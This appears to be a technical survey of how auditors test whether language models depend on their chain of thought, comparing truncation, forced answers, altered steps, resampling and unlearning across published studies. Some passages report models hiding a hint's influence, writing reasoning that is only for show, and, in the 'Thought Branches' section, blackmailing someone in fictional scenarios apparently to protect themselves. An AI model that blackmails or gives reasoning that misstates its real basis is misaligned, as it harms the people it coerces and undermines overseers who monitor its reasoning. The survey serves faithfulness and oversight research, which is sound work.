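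Auditors can instead search for backups one at a time. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) proposes a formal version of this search for sequences of actions. It replaces the cause with an action that does nothing, finds what causes the effect now, replaces that too, and continues until no cause remains. With text, the auditor would delete the most influential sentence, score the others again and repeat. Mueller points out that this kind of search suits preemption better than overdetermination. If A and B are both in use, deleting either one alone changes little, so the auditor may have no reason to start with them.

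Testing random subsets of sentences, as ContextCite does, avoids having to guess which sentences overlap. If each sentence has an even chance of staying, B is absent half the time, and in those cases deleting A causes a drop of 0.40. The average drop is again 0.21. More copies make the effect harder to find. With five interchangeable sentences, any one of them matters only when the other four are gone, which happens in 1 of 16 subsets. A formula that gives each sentence a single weight also can't show that two sentences replace each other, so the auditor should compare the effect of A with and without B. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that leave-one-out was a reasonable way to choose which passages to keep in a prompt on a small budget, but less accurate than Shapley values.

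Building up from no evidence, by adding each sentence on its own to an otherwise empty prompt, takes about as many model runs as leave-one-out. In the example, A and B each raise confidence by 0.40 on their own, but deleting one lowers it by only 0.02, which clearly shows that they are redundant. This test can overstate a sentence's role, because a sentence may be enough on its own even if the model ignores it when the full text is present. It also misses evidence that works only in combination, as in the last row of the earlier table. Mueller recommends testing network components in both directions too, by activating inactive ones as well as disabling active ones.

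Joint removal, random subsets and building up cannot remove parametric knowledge, so all three may show little effect if the model learned the trial's result in training. The auditor then has to change the evidence instead of deleting it, as Windisch and colleagues did when they reversed the results in cancer trial abstracts.

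## Does cutting a chain of thought short show whether the model relied on it?

A model's chain of thought counts as evidence because it should support the answer that follows, but the model may have been able to give the same answer without it. To test this, an auditor can cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer from what is left. If the new answer matches the original even after a large cut, the missing reasoning may not have mattered.

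### Early answering

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test as "early answering". The model first reasons and answers as usual. The researchers then split the reasoning into sentences and make the model answer with none of them, then with only the first, then with the first two, and so on. The measured response is how often the forced answer matches the original.

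One of their questions is about the imaginary Huhulians, 30% of whom own at least one TV. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. In the model's four-sentence reasoning, the first two sentences restate the figures, the third multiplies them to get 7.2%, and the last names option D. The answers and probabilities below are invented to show how a test on this question might go.

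| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reasoning removed | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Forced answer (illustrative) | B | B | D | D | D |
| Probability of D (illustrative) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fall in the log-probability of D | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0 |

Option B, 24%, is a tempting wrong answer because that figure appears in the question. The forced answer switches to D after the second sentence, before the model has multiplied anything. The third sentence then raises the probability of D from 0.45 to 0.98. An auditor who recorded only the letters would miss this increase and conclude that the second half of the reasoning had no effect.

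When a cut removes very little of the chain, an auditor learns little from a match between the forced answer and the original. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer in the final steps, so a forced answer that comes after those steps may just repeat it.

### Scoring the fall in probability

The last row of the table is a score from Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, a method for training models to depend more on their written reasoning. If *q* is the question, *a* the original answer and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the reasoning steps, then

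truncation scoreᵢ = ln *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ₙ) − ln *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁).

The score covers step *i* and everything after it, because a cut always removes the end of the text. Subtracting the next step's score gives

scoreᵢ − scoreᵢ₊₁ = ln *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ) − ln *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁),

which is how much step *i* adds to the steps before it. In the example, the third sentence adds 0.78 and the first adds nothing. That zero doesn't mean the model could do without the first sentence, since a later step may build on it.

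LIFT's main score instead comes from replacing a step with an irrelevant fact and letting the model continue reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues added truncation as an independent check because an irrelevant fact may disturb the model simply by being out of place, while truncation leaves the remaining steps as the model wrote them.

For a version of Qwen3-8B trained only for accuracy, the average truncation score was 3.47 on school mathematics problems and 0.15 on yes/no questions. This means that removing reasoning typically made the original answer about 32 times less likely in mathematics but only 1.2 times less likely on the yes/no questions. Some of this gap comes from the form of the answer. If the probability of a yes/no answer falls from 1 to chance (0.5), the score is only 0.69, whereas the probability of a particular number can fall from 0.99 to 0.01, for a score of 4.6. Still, 0.15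 is well below 0.69, so the model seems to have needed its reasoning much less on the yes/no questions.

After LIFT training, the two scores rose to 4.66 and 0.35. The training examples contained replaced steps but no forced answers, so the model is less likely to have merely adapted to the test.

### The original results

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample. The table gives the model's accuracy and the area over the curve for early answering.

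| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Change in accuracy with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | +15.32 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | +1.02 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | +3.77 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 71% | −4.69 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 59% | +4.38 |
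| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 82% | +2.71 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 88% | +2.28 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | +0.77 |

An area of 0.44 means the forced answer differed from the original about 44% of the time, averaged over the cuts. With no reasoning, over 60% of the algebra answers changed, compared with fewer than 10% on each of the last three tasks.

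Lanham and colleagues treat a small area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces when its conclusion is already certain. They don't equate this with unfaithful reasoning. A model could reach an answer immediately and then accurately describe how it did so. Reasoning that changes the answer could still misdescribe the process.

The logic questions had the second-largest area, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy on them by only one point. Reasoning must have turned right answers into wrong ones almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. An auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes, so there is good reason to compare each forced answer with the original. Lanham and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't help.

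Another possible explanation is that the model had low confidence in many of its answers. It got only 42% of the logic questions right without reasoning, and when one option is only slightly more probable than another, any small disturbance may change the answer. The early answering test has no matched control, such as an equally disruptive edit that leaves the reasoning intact, so some of the 0.26 may reflect this instability.

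### Mistakes, dots and paraphrases

Three companion tests covered other ways the reasoning might mislead a reader. In the first, another language model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In the Huhulian example, the edited sentence gave 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose C, 4.67%. Across the eight tasks, the areas ranged from 0.52 on algebra to 0.07 on easy science, and the tasks ranked in almost the same order as for early answering.

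The second test replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model benefits only from having more text to process before it answers. The dots didn't improve accuracy, and on two tasks accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because the dots were unlike the training data. The third test checked whether the choice of words carried hidden information. A model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the start of the reasoning, the original model finished it, and accuracy barely changed.

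Each test makes one explanation less likely, at least for this model. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently check how the model reached its answers, and so could not know whether they had covered every possible explanation.

### Does the test measure ability?

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues only tested removing all the reasoning, because they had found that this predicted the results of the full test well. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models kept the same answer more often when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, and that a less capable model may be better where faithful reasoning matters.

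Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so a model's answers with and without reasoning match whenever both are correct. If its accuracy is *a* with reasoning and *b* without, the two answers must match on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. On easy science, where both accuracies are 96%, that minimum is 92%. On algebra, the accuracies are 43% and 28%, which add up to less than 100%, so there is no minimum. A model that is very accurate on an easy task both with and without reasoning will therefore have a nearly flat curve, whatever part the reasoning plays when it is present.

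Weak models can also give the same answer with and without reasoning because they tend to pick certain answer letters. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) points out this bias in some models. A model that always picks "A" never changes its answer, and in the paper's version of TruthfulQA, where the right option is always A, it would also score 100%.

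To correct for this, they shuffled the options and asked the model again without reasoning. They then calculated

normalised score = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling).

In an invented example, a small model always picks "A", so both shares are 100% and its score is 1. A capable model gives the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time. Shuffling usually moves its preferred option to a new letter, so it picks the same letter only 25% of the time, and its score is 3.6 (90% divided by 25%). The small model looked slightly less faithful than the capable one before the correction (100% against 90%), but looks much more faithful after it (1 against 3.6).

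Bentham and colleagues tested three families of open models. In the smallest family, Pythia, the uncorrected measure had a V shape similar to the one Lanham and colleagues found: the least and most capable models kept their answers most often. The correction largely flattened this curve. In Llama 2, larger models kept their answers more often with or without the correction, which supports the original finding. But the trend seemed to begin below 7 billion parameters, so 13 billion is not a general turning point.

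Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised measure, compared with 2.5% in the original. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the normalised measure captures faithfulness, since it would imply that models become less faithful simply by getting better at a task.

The correction itself produces some of that 74%. An accurate model picks the right option even when its letter changes, so it rarely gives the same letter after shuffling, and dividing by that small rate gives a high score. The criticism still holds, because the *a* + *b* − 1 rule links the uncorrected measure to accuracy too, at least for strong models. The criticism applies most directly to the deepest cut. Intermediate cuts provide more information, but a model that doesn't need any of its reasoning will usually keep its answer there too.

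### Answer trajectories

Newer reasoning models often write over a thousand tokens before answering, so the auditor can make many more cuts. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence. They inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening words or symbols of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. The resulting series of answers is called an answer trajectory.

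Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. Datta and colleagues infer that models often reach their final answer early, and that much of the later text explains that answer.

The averages combine very different tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Never changed, after smoothing | Brief flips per question |
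|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 2.02 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 3.40 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.26 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.14 |

A brief flip is a switch to another answer that reverses within a few sentences. The researchers treat flips as noise, and their smoothing counts a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences in a row. That is reasonable for finding where an answer settles, but the flips also show that a single forced answer can depend on exactly where the auditor cuts the chain of thought.

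In mathematics, the answer usually did change. Removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 60 percentage points on the mathematics questions and by 15 on multiple choice. The paper's title describes tool choice well but is misleading for mathematics.

An unchanged answer also doesn't always mean that the model had the right answer from the start. Datta and colleagues ran the same test on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions, but the model got only 5.2% of all the questions right. So on at least 34% of them, it gave the same wrong answer throughout. Some of these answers may have been default guesses that the reasoning failed to improve.

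A model can rely on later reasoning even if removing it doesn't change the answer. For example, the model may use that reasoning to check a first guess, and would have changed its answer if the check had failed. Truncation can't detect this kind of reliance, because it removes the check without showing what the model would do if the check failed.

### Forced answers, probes and a reader

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. One was a probe trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. The other was a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and predicted which answer the first model would give. The researchers instructed Gemini not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear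 sign of the answer.

They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the easier set, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the reader's predictions became as accurate only later. On the harder set, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

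The researchers summarised this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the two methods improved at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
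| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90% probability to the model's eventual answer from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

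Agreement between probes and forced answers is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. A probe doesn't interrupt the model, so an unusual prompt can't explain its result, but it may pick up information that the model never uses. Together, they are good evidence that on the easier questions the answer was available early.

The reader was told not to use its own knowledge, so it was bound to lag behind these methods on any question the model could answer without reasoning. The gap shows that the text hadn't yet revealed an answer the model could already give. That matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the reasoning was for show.

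In another of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first rated the Python 2 answer most likely, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. If it had been forced to answer shortly before that step, it would probably have given the wrong answer with high confidence. An auditor who saw only the first 37 steps might then have dismissed the remaining steps as having no effect on the answer.

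In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on the easier questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Moments of backtracking, sudden insight or reconsideration were less than half as frequent in these responses (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the others). The researchers take this as evidence that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty in the model. However, they found no consistent link between when the model reconsidered and nearby shifts in the probe's confidence.

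### What a forced answer measures

To give a forced answer, the model must stop reasoning midway and answer immediately, which it rarely has to do in normal use. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues ended the thinking, typed the start of a formatted answer and let the model add a single token. Like any other removal operator, forcing an answer can create artefacts.

Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, show a likely case. Their forced answers became less likely to match the final answer in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes showed no such decline. Lost evidence can't explain this, because later cuts removed less of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may rely too heavily on whatever it was working out at that moment. If it has just been discussing option C, it may answer C. An auditor can look for such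 problems by forcing an answer after the complete reasoning and checking that it matches the original, and by trying several wordings of the prompt.

Having to answer at the cut also makes the model compute something new, because without the interruption it might not have worked out an answer until much later. A correct forced answer after two sentences shows that the model *can* answer from the question and those two sentences, but not that it had already done so or that its original answer came about in the same way. This is the problem of preemption again, with the model's unwritten reasoning as the backup. The problem may become more common because models may get better at reasoning without writing anything down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that they do so when their initial training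 makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture.

Redundant reasoning can also hide reliance. Suppose a model works out an answer in its first 300 words and then checks it twice by other methods. Cutting the last two-thirds leaves the first derivation in place, so the answer stays the same. The answer would probably also stay the same if the auditor removed the first derivation and left a later one, but truncation can't do this because it only removes the end.

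Cutting a chain of thought short sometimes corrects a wrong answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 500 mathematics problems. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of the model's reasoning and added a statement that it had enough information to answer. With 75% of its reasoning, the model still solved more than nine-tenths of the problems it had originally got right. With 50% it solved about three-quarters of them, and with 25% nearly half. It also solved some of the problems it had originally got wrong, and it solved a larger share of those when more of the reasoning was cut.

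Han and colleagues blame the original errors on overthinking, in which unnecessary later steps lead the model away from a good answer. But chance may account for some of the corrections. Han and colleagues selected problems that the model had failed on one attempt, and a model that solves a problem half the time will often succeed on the next attempt whatever the auditor removes. Having the model answer again with its full reasoning in place would show how often this happens.

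If overthinking is the cause, the original wrong answer depended on the reasoning that the cut removed. An auditor who tracks agreement with the original answer would see a change and correctly count it as a sign of dependence. Tracking accuracy instead would show an improvement, which might lead the auditor to conclude that the model didn't need the later steps, because accuracy measures whether the reasoning helped rather than whether the model used it.

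Letting the model continue from the cut avoids the unusual prompt. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does this by removing the end of the reasoning and having the model write a new ending. The paper finds that correct original answers are more likely to reappear than wrong ones, so it treats a reappearing answer as more trustworthy. This is a sensible test of whether an answer is reliable, but a poor test of whether it relied on the missing text, because the model may write much the same reasoning again and its answer may depend on that reasoning both times.

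## Do altered reasoning steps reveal more than missing ones?

Truncation tests whether a model needs the reasoning that the auditor cuts, while altering a step tests whether the model follows it. A model may follow a step it doesn't need. Suppose it writes "12 boxes of 15 make 180" on the way to an answer. If the auditor deletes the line, the model may work out 180 again, but if the auditor changes 180 to 190, the same model may carry on with 190. Another model may need to write the multiplication down to get it right, yet still correct the 190.

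Missing steps often have little effect on recent models' accuracy. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were as accurate with some steps skipped as with all steps present (99% and 98%, respectively). Altering a step tests reliance more directly because it changes the step's content.

### Two routes to an answer

A model that reasons before answering can still read the question when it answers. Information can therefore pass from the question into the written reasoning and on to the answer, or it can go straight from the question to the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use these two routes to define three properties of a chain of thought. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, then

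- *C* is sufficient if the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, so that the reasoning alone leaves little doubt about the answer;
- *C* is complete if *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, so that the prompt adds almost nothing for someone who has read the reasoning;
- *C* is necessary if *A* depends causally on *C*, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

No property guarantees the others. For example, a chain of thought may contain everything needed to reach the answer even when the model answers directly from the question. Only necessity requires an experiment, because an auditor can't tell from a transcript what the model would have done with different reasoning.

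Jia and colleagues tried measuring necessity by removal. They stopped the model from reading its reasoning when it answered, and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved:

removal score = *D*_KL( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) ),

where *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its reasoning, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The removal score nevertheless ranked Qwen3 lower, so the researchers consider it unreliable on its own. But acknowledging a hint is a matter of completeness. A model can report everything that influenced it and still not need its written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't prove that the score measures necessity badly.

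### Continuing from a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue to a new answer, much as Lanham and colleagues did when they inserted mistakes. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others asserted a wrong option, ruled out the right one or reversed a conclusion.

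They then sorted the continuations, using another language model as the main judge. In a silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer as if the edit were not there. In self-correction, it points out the mistake and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. The table shows the results for 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

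| Task | Accuracy before any edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning has little effect on a model's answers to easy tasks but constrains its answers to hard ones. The table alone can't establish this, because only the school mathematics questions received numerical edits, and wrong numbers might affect models less than wrong statements do. The researchers therefore tried both kinds of edit on school mathematics and on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

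| Error carried through | School mathematics | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edit | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Edit in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The harder task raised the rate for both kinds of edit. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

Those percentages understate the importance of the type of edit, because its effects on different kinds of problems partly cancel in the regression. On the hard arithmetic problems, numerical edits succeeded 46 percentage points more often than edits in words. On logic and counting puzzles, they succeeded slightly less often, probably because the changed number was irrelevant there. Difficulty matters for both types of edit, but an edit is much more effective when it damages the calculation that leads to the answer.

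Two further results support the role of difficulty. Across 29 MMLU subjects, with the same question format and types of edit, the share of errors carried through ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for facts about the world. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma, carried more errors through on all three tasks (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%). A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fit the pattern less well, carrying through only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, which Jia and Mu attribute to self-checking learned in training.

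### What counts as following an error

A wrong final answer doesn't prove that the model used the altered step, since a model near the limit of its ability may go wrong after any disturbance. Jia and Mu offer some evidence against this explanation. Words that appeared only in the edit turned up more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that bypassed the edit. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies a stricter criterion by giving each intervention a known target answer and checking whether the model switches to it. In the boxes example, an auditor would count only the answer that follows from 190.

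The labels are also imperfect. Two people checked 500 continuations for whether an error had carried through. They always agreed, and they matched the original labels in 96.2% of cases. The mismatches were concentrated in the hard reasoning tasks, where the checkers found that 24% of errors in a random sample had carried through, compared with 44% under the original labels. The automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. The checkers' rates for general knowledge and school mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the order of the tasks is unchanged, but the 40.9% figure is probably too high. The multi-step arithmetic problems should not have this fault because their answers are whole numbers, although the checkers didn't examine the numerical edits in those problems.

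The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the judge labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% as silent bypass, depending on its instructions. Models can also correct an error without identifying it. In one case from *Fragile Thoughts*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes, never named the arithmetic error, and still got the right answer.

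Even when a model clearly bypasses an altered reasoning step, this may be a case of preemption, where the model normally relies on the step and uses the question only as a backup. The altered number often contradicts the question, which may prompt the model to recalculate when it would otherwise have trusted its own reasoning.

### Where in the chain a step matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also altered one step and cut the rest, but they measured the model's preferences immediately instead of letting it continue. They recorded the lead of the right answer over the strongest wrong one, in logits, and calculated

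score = 100 × (lead with clean reasoning − lead with altered reasoning) / |lead with clean reasoning|.

In a made-up example, the score is 75 if the lead falls from 4 to 1 and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. The researchers also divide each lead by a constant meant to make different models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the formula.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step, other than the first, whose alteration does the most damage. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Its position varies more in their detailed results. The horizon was the fifth or sixth of eight steps in school mathematics, and the ninth to eleventh of twelve in a bracket-matching task. In a logic task with 16 steps, it was the last step for two of the three models, so the conclusion about later steps could not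 apply. They also acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model does not rely on the altered step or that the steps before it are already enough.

The strangest result came from Gemma-2-9B on the logic task. It was right 99.0% of the time, but its average score was −52.5, so altering and shortening its reasoning increased the right answer's lead by about half. On the same task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.6 and DeepSeek-Coder 84.3. The researchers infer that Gemma was rationalising an answer it already had. The result does suggest that Gemma didn't need the full chain, but the chain still affected the model by making it less sure. The edits may also have contributed. One changed "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "no" might favour the answer "false" regardless of the logic.

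Both studies on school mathematics tested Gemma-2-9B. In Ye and colleagues' test, altering a step removed 61.5% of the right answer's lead on average, while in Jia and Mu's, only 3.9% of errors led to a wrong answer. These results can both be true because a lead can shrink a great deal without disappearing, and because Jia and Mu let the model go on reasoning, which gave it the chance to redo the calculation.

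Letting the model continue reasoning after an altered step also changes which steps seem important. Jia and Mu found that errors carried through in 33.5% of cases when they altered a step a quarter of the way through, and in 22.5% when they altered one three-quarters of the way through. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error. When the model must answer at once, cutting its reasoning off early leaves most of the work undone, whatever the altered step contains.

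### Missing endings and wrong numbers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared removing reasoning steps with altering them on the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They steered each model to reason in the language of the question, then either removed the last third of the reasoning or changed a number in its last sentence, and had the model answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell. The first two models are versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen and Llama.

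| Model | German, last third removed | German, wrong number | English, last third removed | English, wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | 30 | 57 | 26 | 16 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 36 | 48 | 22 | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 | 10 | 76 | 22 |

In most languages, one wrong number in the reasoning hurt the DeepSeek-R1 versions more than removing the last third of it. In German, R1-Qwen-32B gave the planted number as its answer 43% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so 7% of the time, but it lost most of its accuracy without the last third of its reasoning. An auditor would therefore judge Qwen3 more dependent on its reasoning than the two DeepSeek-R1 versions if they tested only truncation, and less dependent if they tested only wrong numbers.

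Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have seen these problems in training. That could explain why it resisted the wrong number, but not why it did so badly without the last third of its reasoning. Redundancy may explain both, because the end of a chain of thought often repeats the result. Changing the result in the last sentence then leaves other copies, whereas removing the last third may remove them all. A model that repeats the planted number has followed the stated conclusion, but it may not have used the calculation leading to it.

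### Replacing a step with one the model might have written

An inserted error also causes distribution shift, because the model has to continue from a sentence it might never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by resampling. They go back to the start of a sentence and have the model write the rest of its reasoning again, 100 times. They keep the versions in which the new sentence means something different from the old one, and compare the resulting answers with those from 100 runs that keep the sentence:

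importance = *D*_KL( *p*(answer | step replaced) ‖ *p*(answer | step kept) ).

They applied this resampling method to 20 solutions of 10 difficult mathematics problems, all written by one 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and compared it with forcing an answer after each sentence. Forcing answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

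Suppose a model decides to solve a problem by converting a number to binary, and always does the conversion correctly afterwards. If it is forced to answer right after the decision, it will probably be wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet, so this test attributes all the importance to the conversion and none to the decision. Resampling does show that the decision matters, since a different plan would have led to different calculations. But if the model writes the conversion the same way every time, resampling produces few alternatives to compare it with, and the conversion may seem unimportant even if the answer depends on it.

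A model may also return to an idea after the auditor replaces the sentence that contained it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted the attempts. They studied fictional scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect on that choice. The reason a model gives for an action may therefore have little to do with why it acts.

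The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought had almost no effect on average. Resampled sentences, which the model itself had produced at that point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Artificial edits can therefore understate how much a model relies on its reasoning. But the model didn't simply ignore the handwritten sentences. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of them changed the plan in the surrounding text, compared with 67.4% of the resampled ones.

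### Erasing a step from the weights

When an auditor deletes or alters a step, the model may still know the fact the step stated. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the fact from the model instead. They briefly train the model to make the words of one step less likely, then ask it the question again and have it answer without written reasoning. If erasing any one of the steps changes the answer, they count the chain of thought as faithful.

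They compared unlearning with inserting a mistake into the written reasoning, using four small models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3 8B on hard school science questions, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 16.2%. For Phi-3 on yes/no questions that need several facts, unlearning changed 22.2% and inserted mistakes changed 49.7%.

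The training could also damage the model in general. To check, the researchers tested each altered model on 20 other questions from the same set. Llama 3 8B kept 98.3% of its answers to the science questions. A chain has about five steps, each giving side effects a chance to change the answer, so at that rate they would affect roughly 8% of questions. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 39.6%.

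Tutek and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the answer. They also had to exclude every question the model answered differently with and without written reasoning, which are the questions where the writing most clearly made a difference. Because the altered model answers without a chain of thought, the test shows whether it uses the knowledge a step expresses, not whether it reads the step. A step's effect correlated only weakly (0.15) with people's ratings of how well it supported the answer.

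### One chain of thought, several verdicts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied different tests to the same chains of thought. They first used a common test that adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its chain of thought fails the test. For each of the three small models they tested, at least 80% of the chains failed.

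They then gave the failed chains two more tests: unlearning, and a version of Lanham and colleagues' filler test, which replaces the reasoning with dots. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the failed chains passed the unlearning test where it could be applied. More than 20% passed the filler test in many settings, and 60% did in one. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with more chains passing the filler test and fewer passing the unlearning test.

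These verdicts conflict only if all three tests measure the same thing. The hint test checks one aspect of completeness, whether the reasoning mentions a known influence. The filler test checks necessity, and unlearning checks the knowledge in the weights. To find out whether a hint could act through reasoning that never mentioned it, Zaman and Srivastava measured the two routes separately. If *x* is the question, *h* the hint, *c* the reasoning written without the hint, *c*_h the reasoning written with it, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer, then

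direct effect = *p*(*x* + *h*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*_h) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

averaged over questions. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning carried some of the hint's influence even though it didn't mention the hint.

Macar and colleagues found something similar by adding reasoning in stages. They took 40 chains of thought that had been influenced by a hint they didn't mention, and added progressively longer opening sections of each to prompts without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the sections got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. An auditor who altered one sentence at a time could easily miss such a gradual influence.

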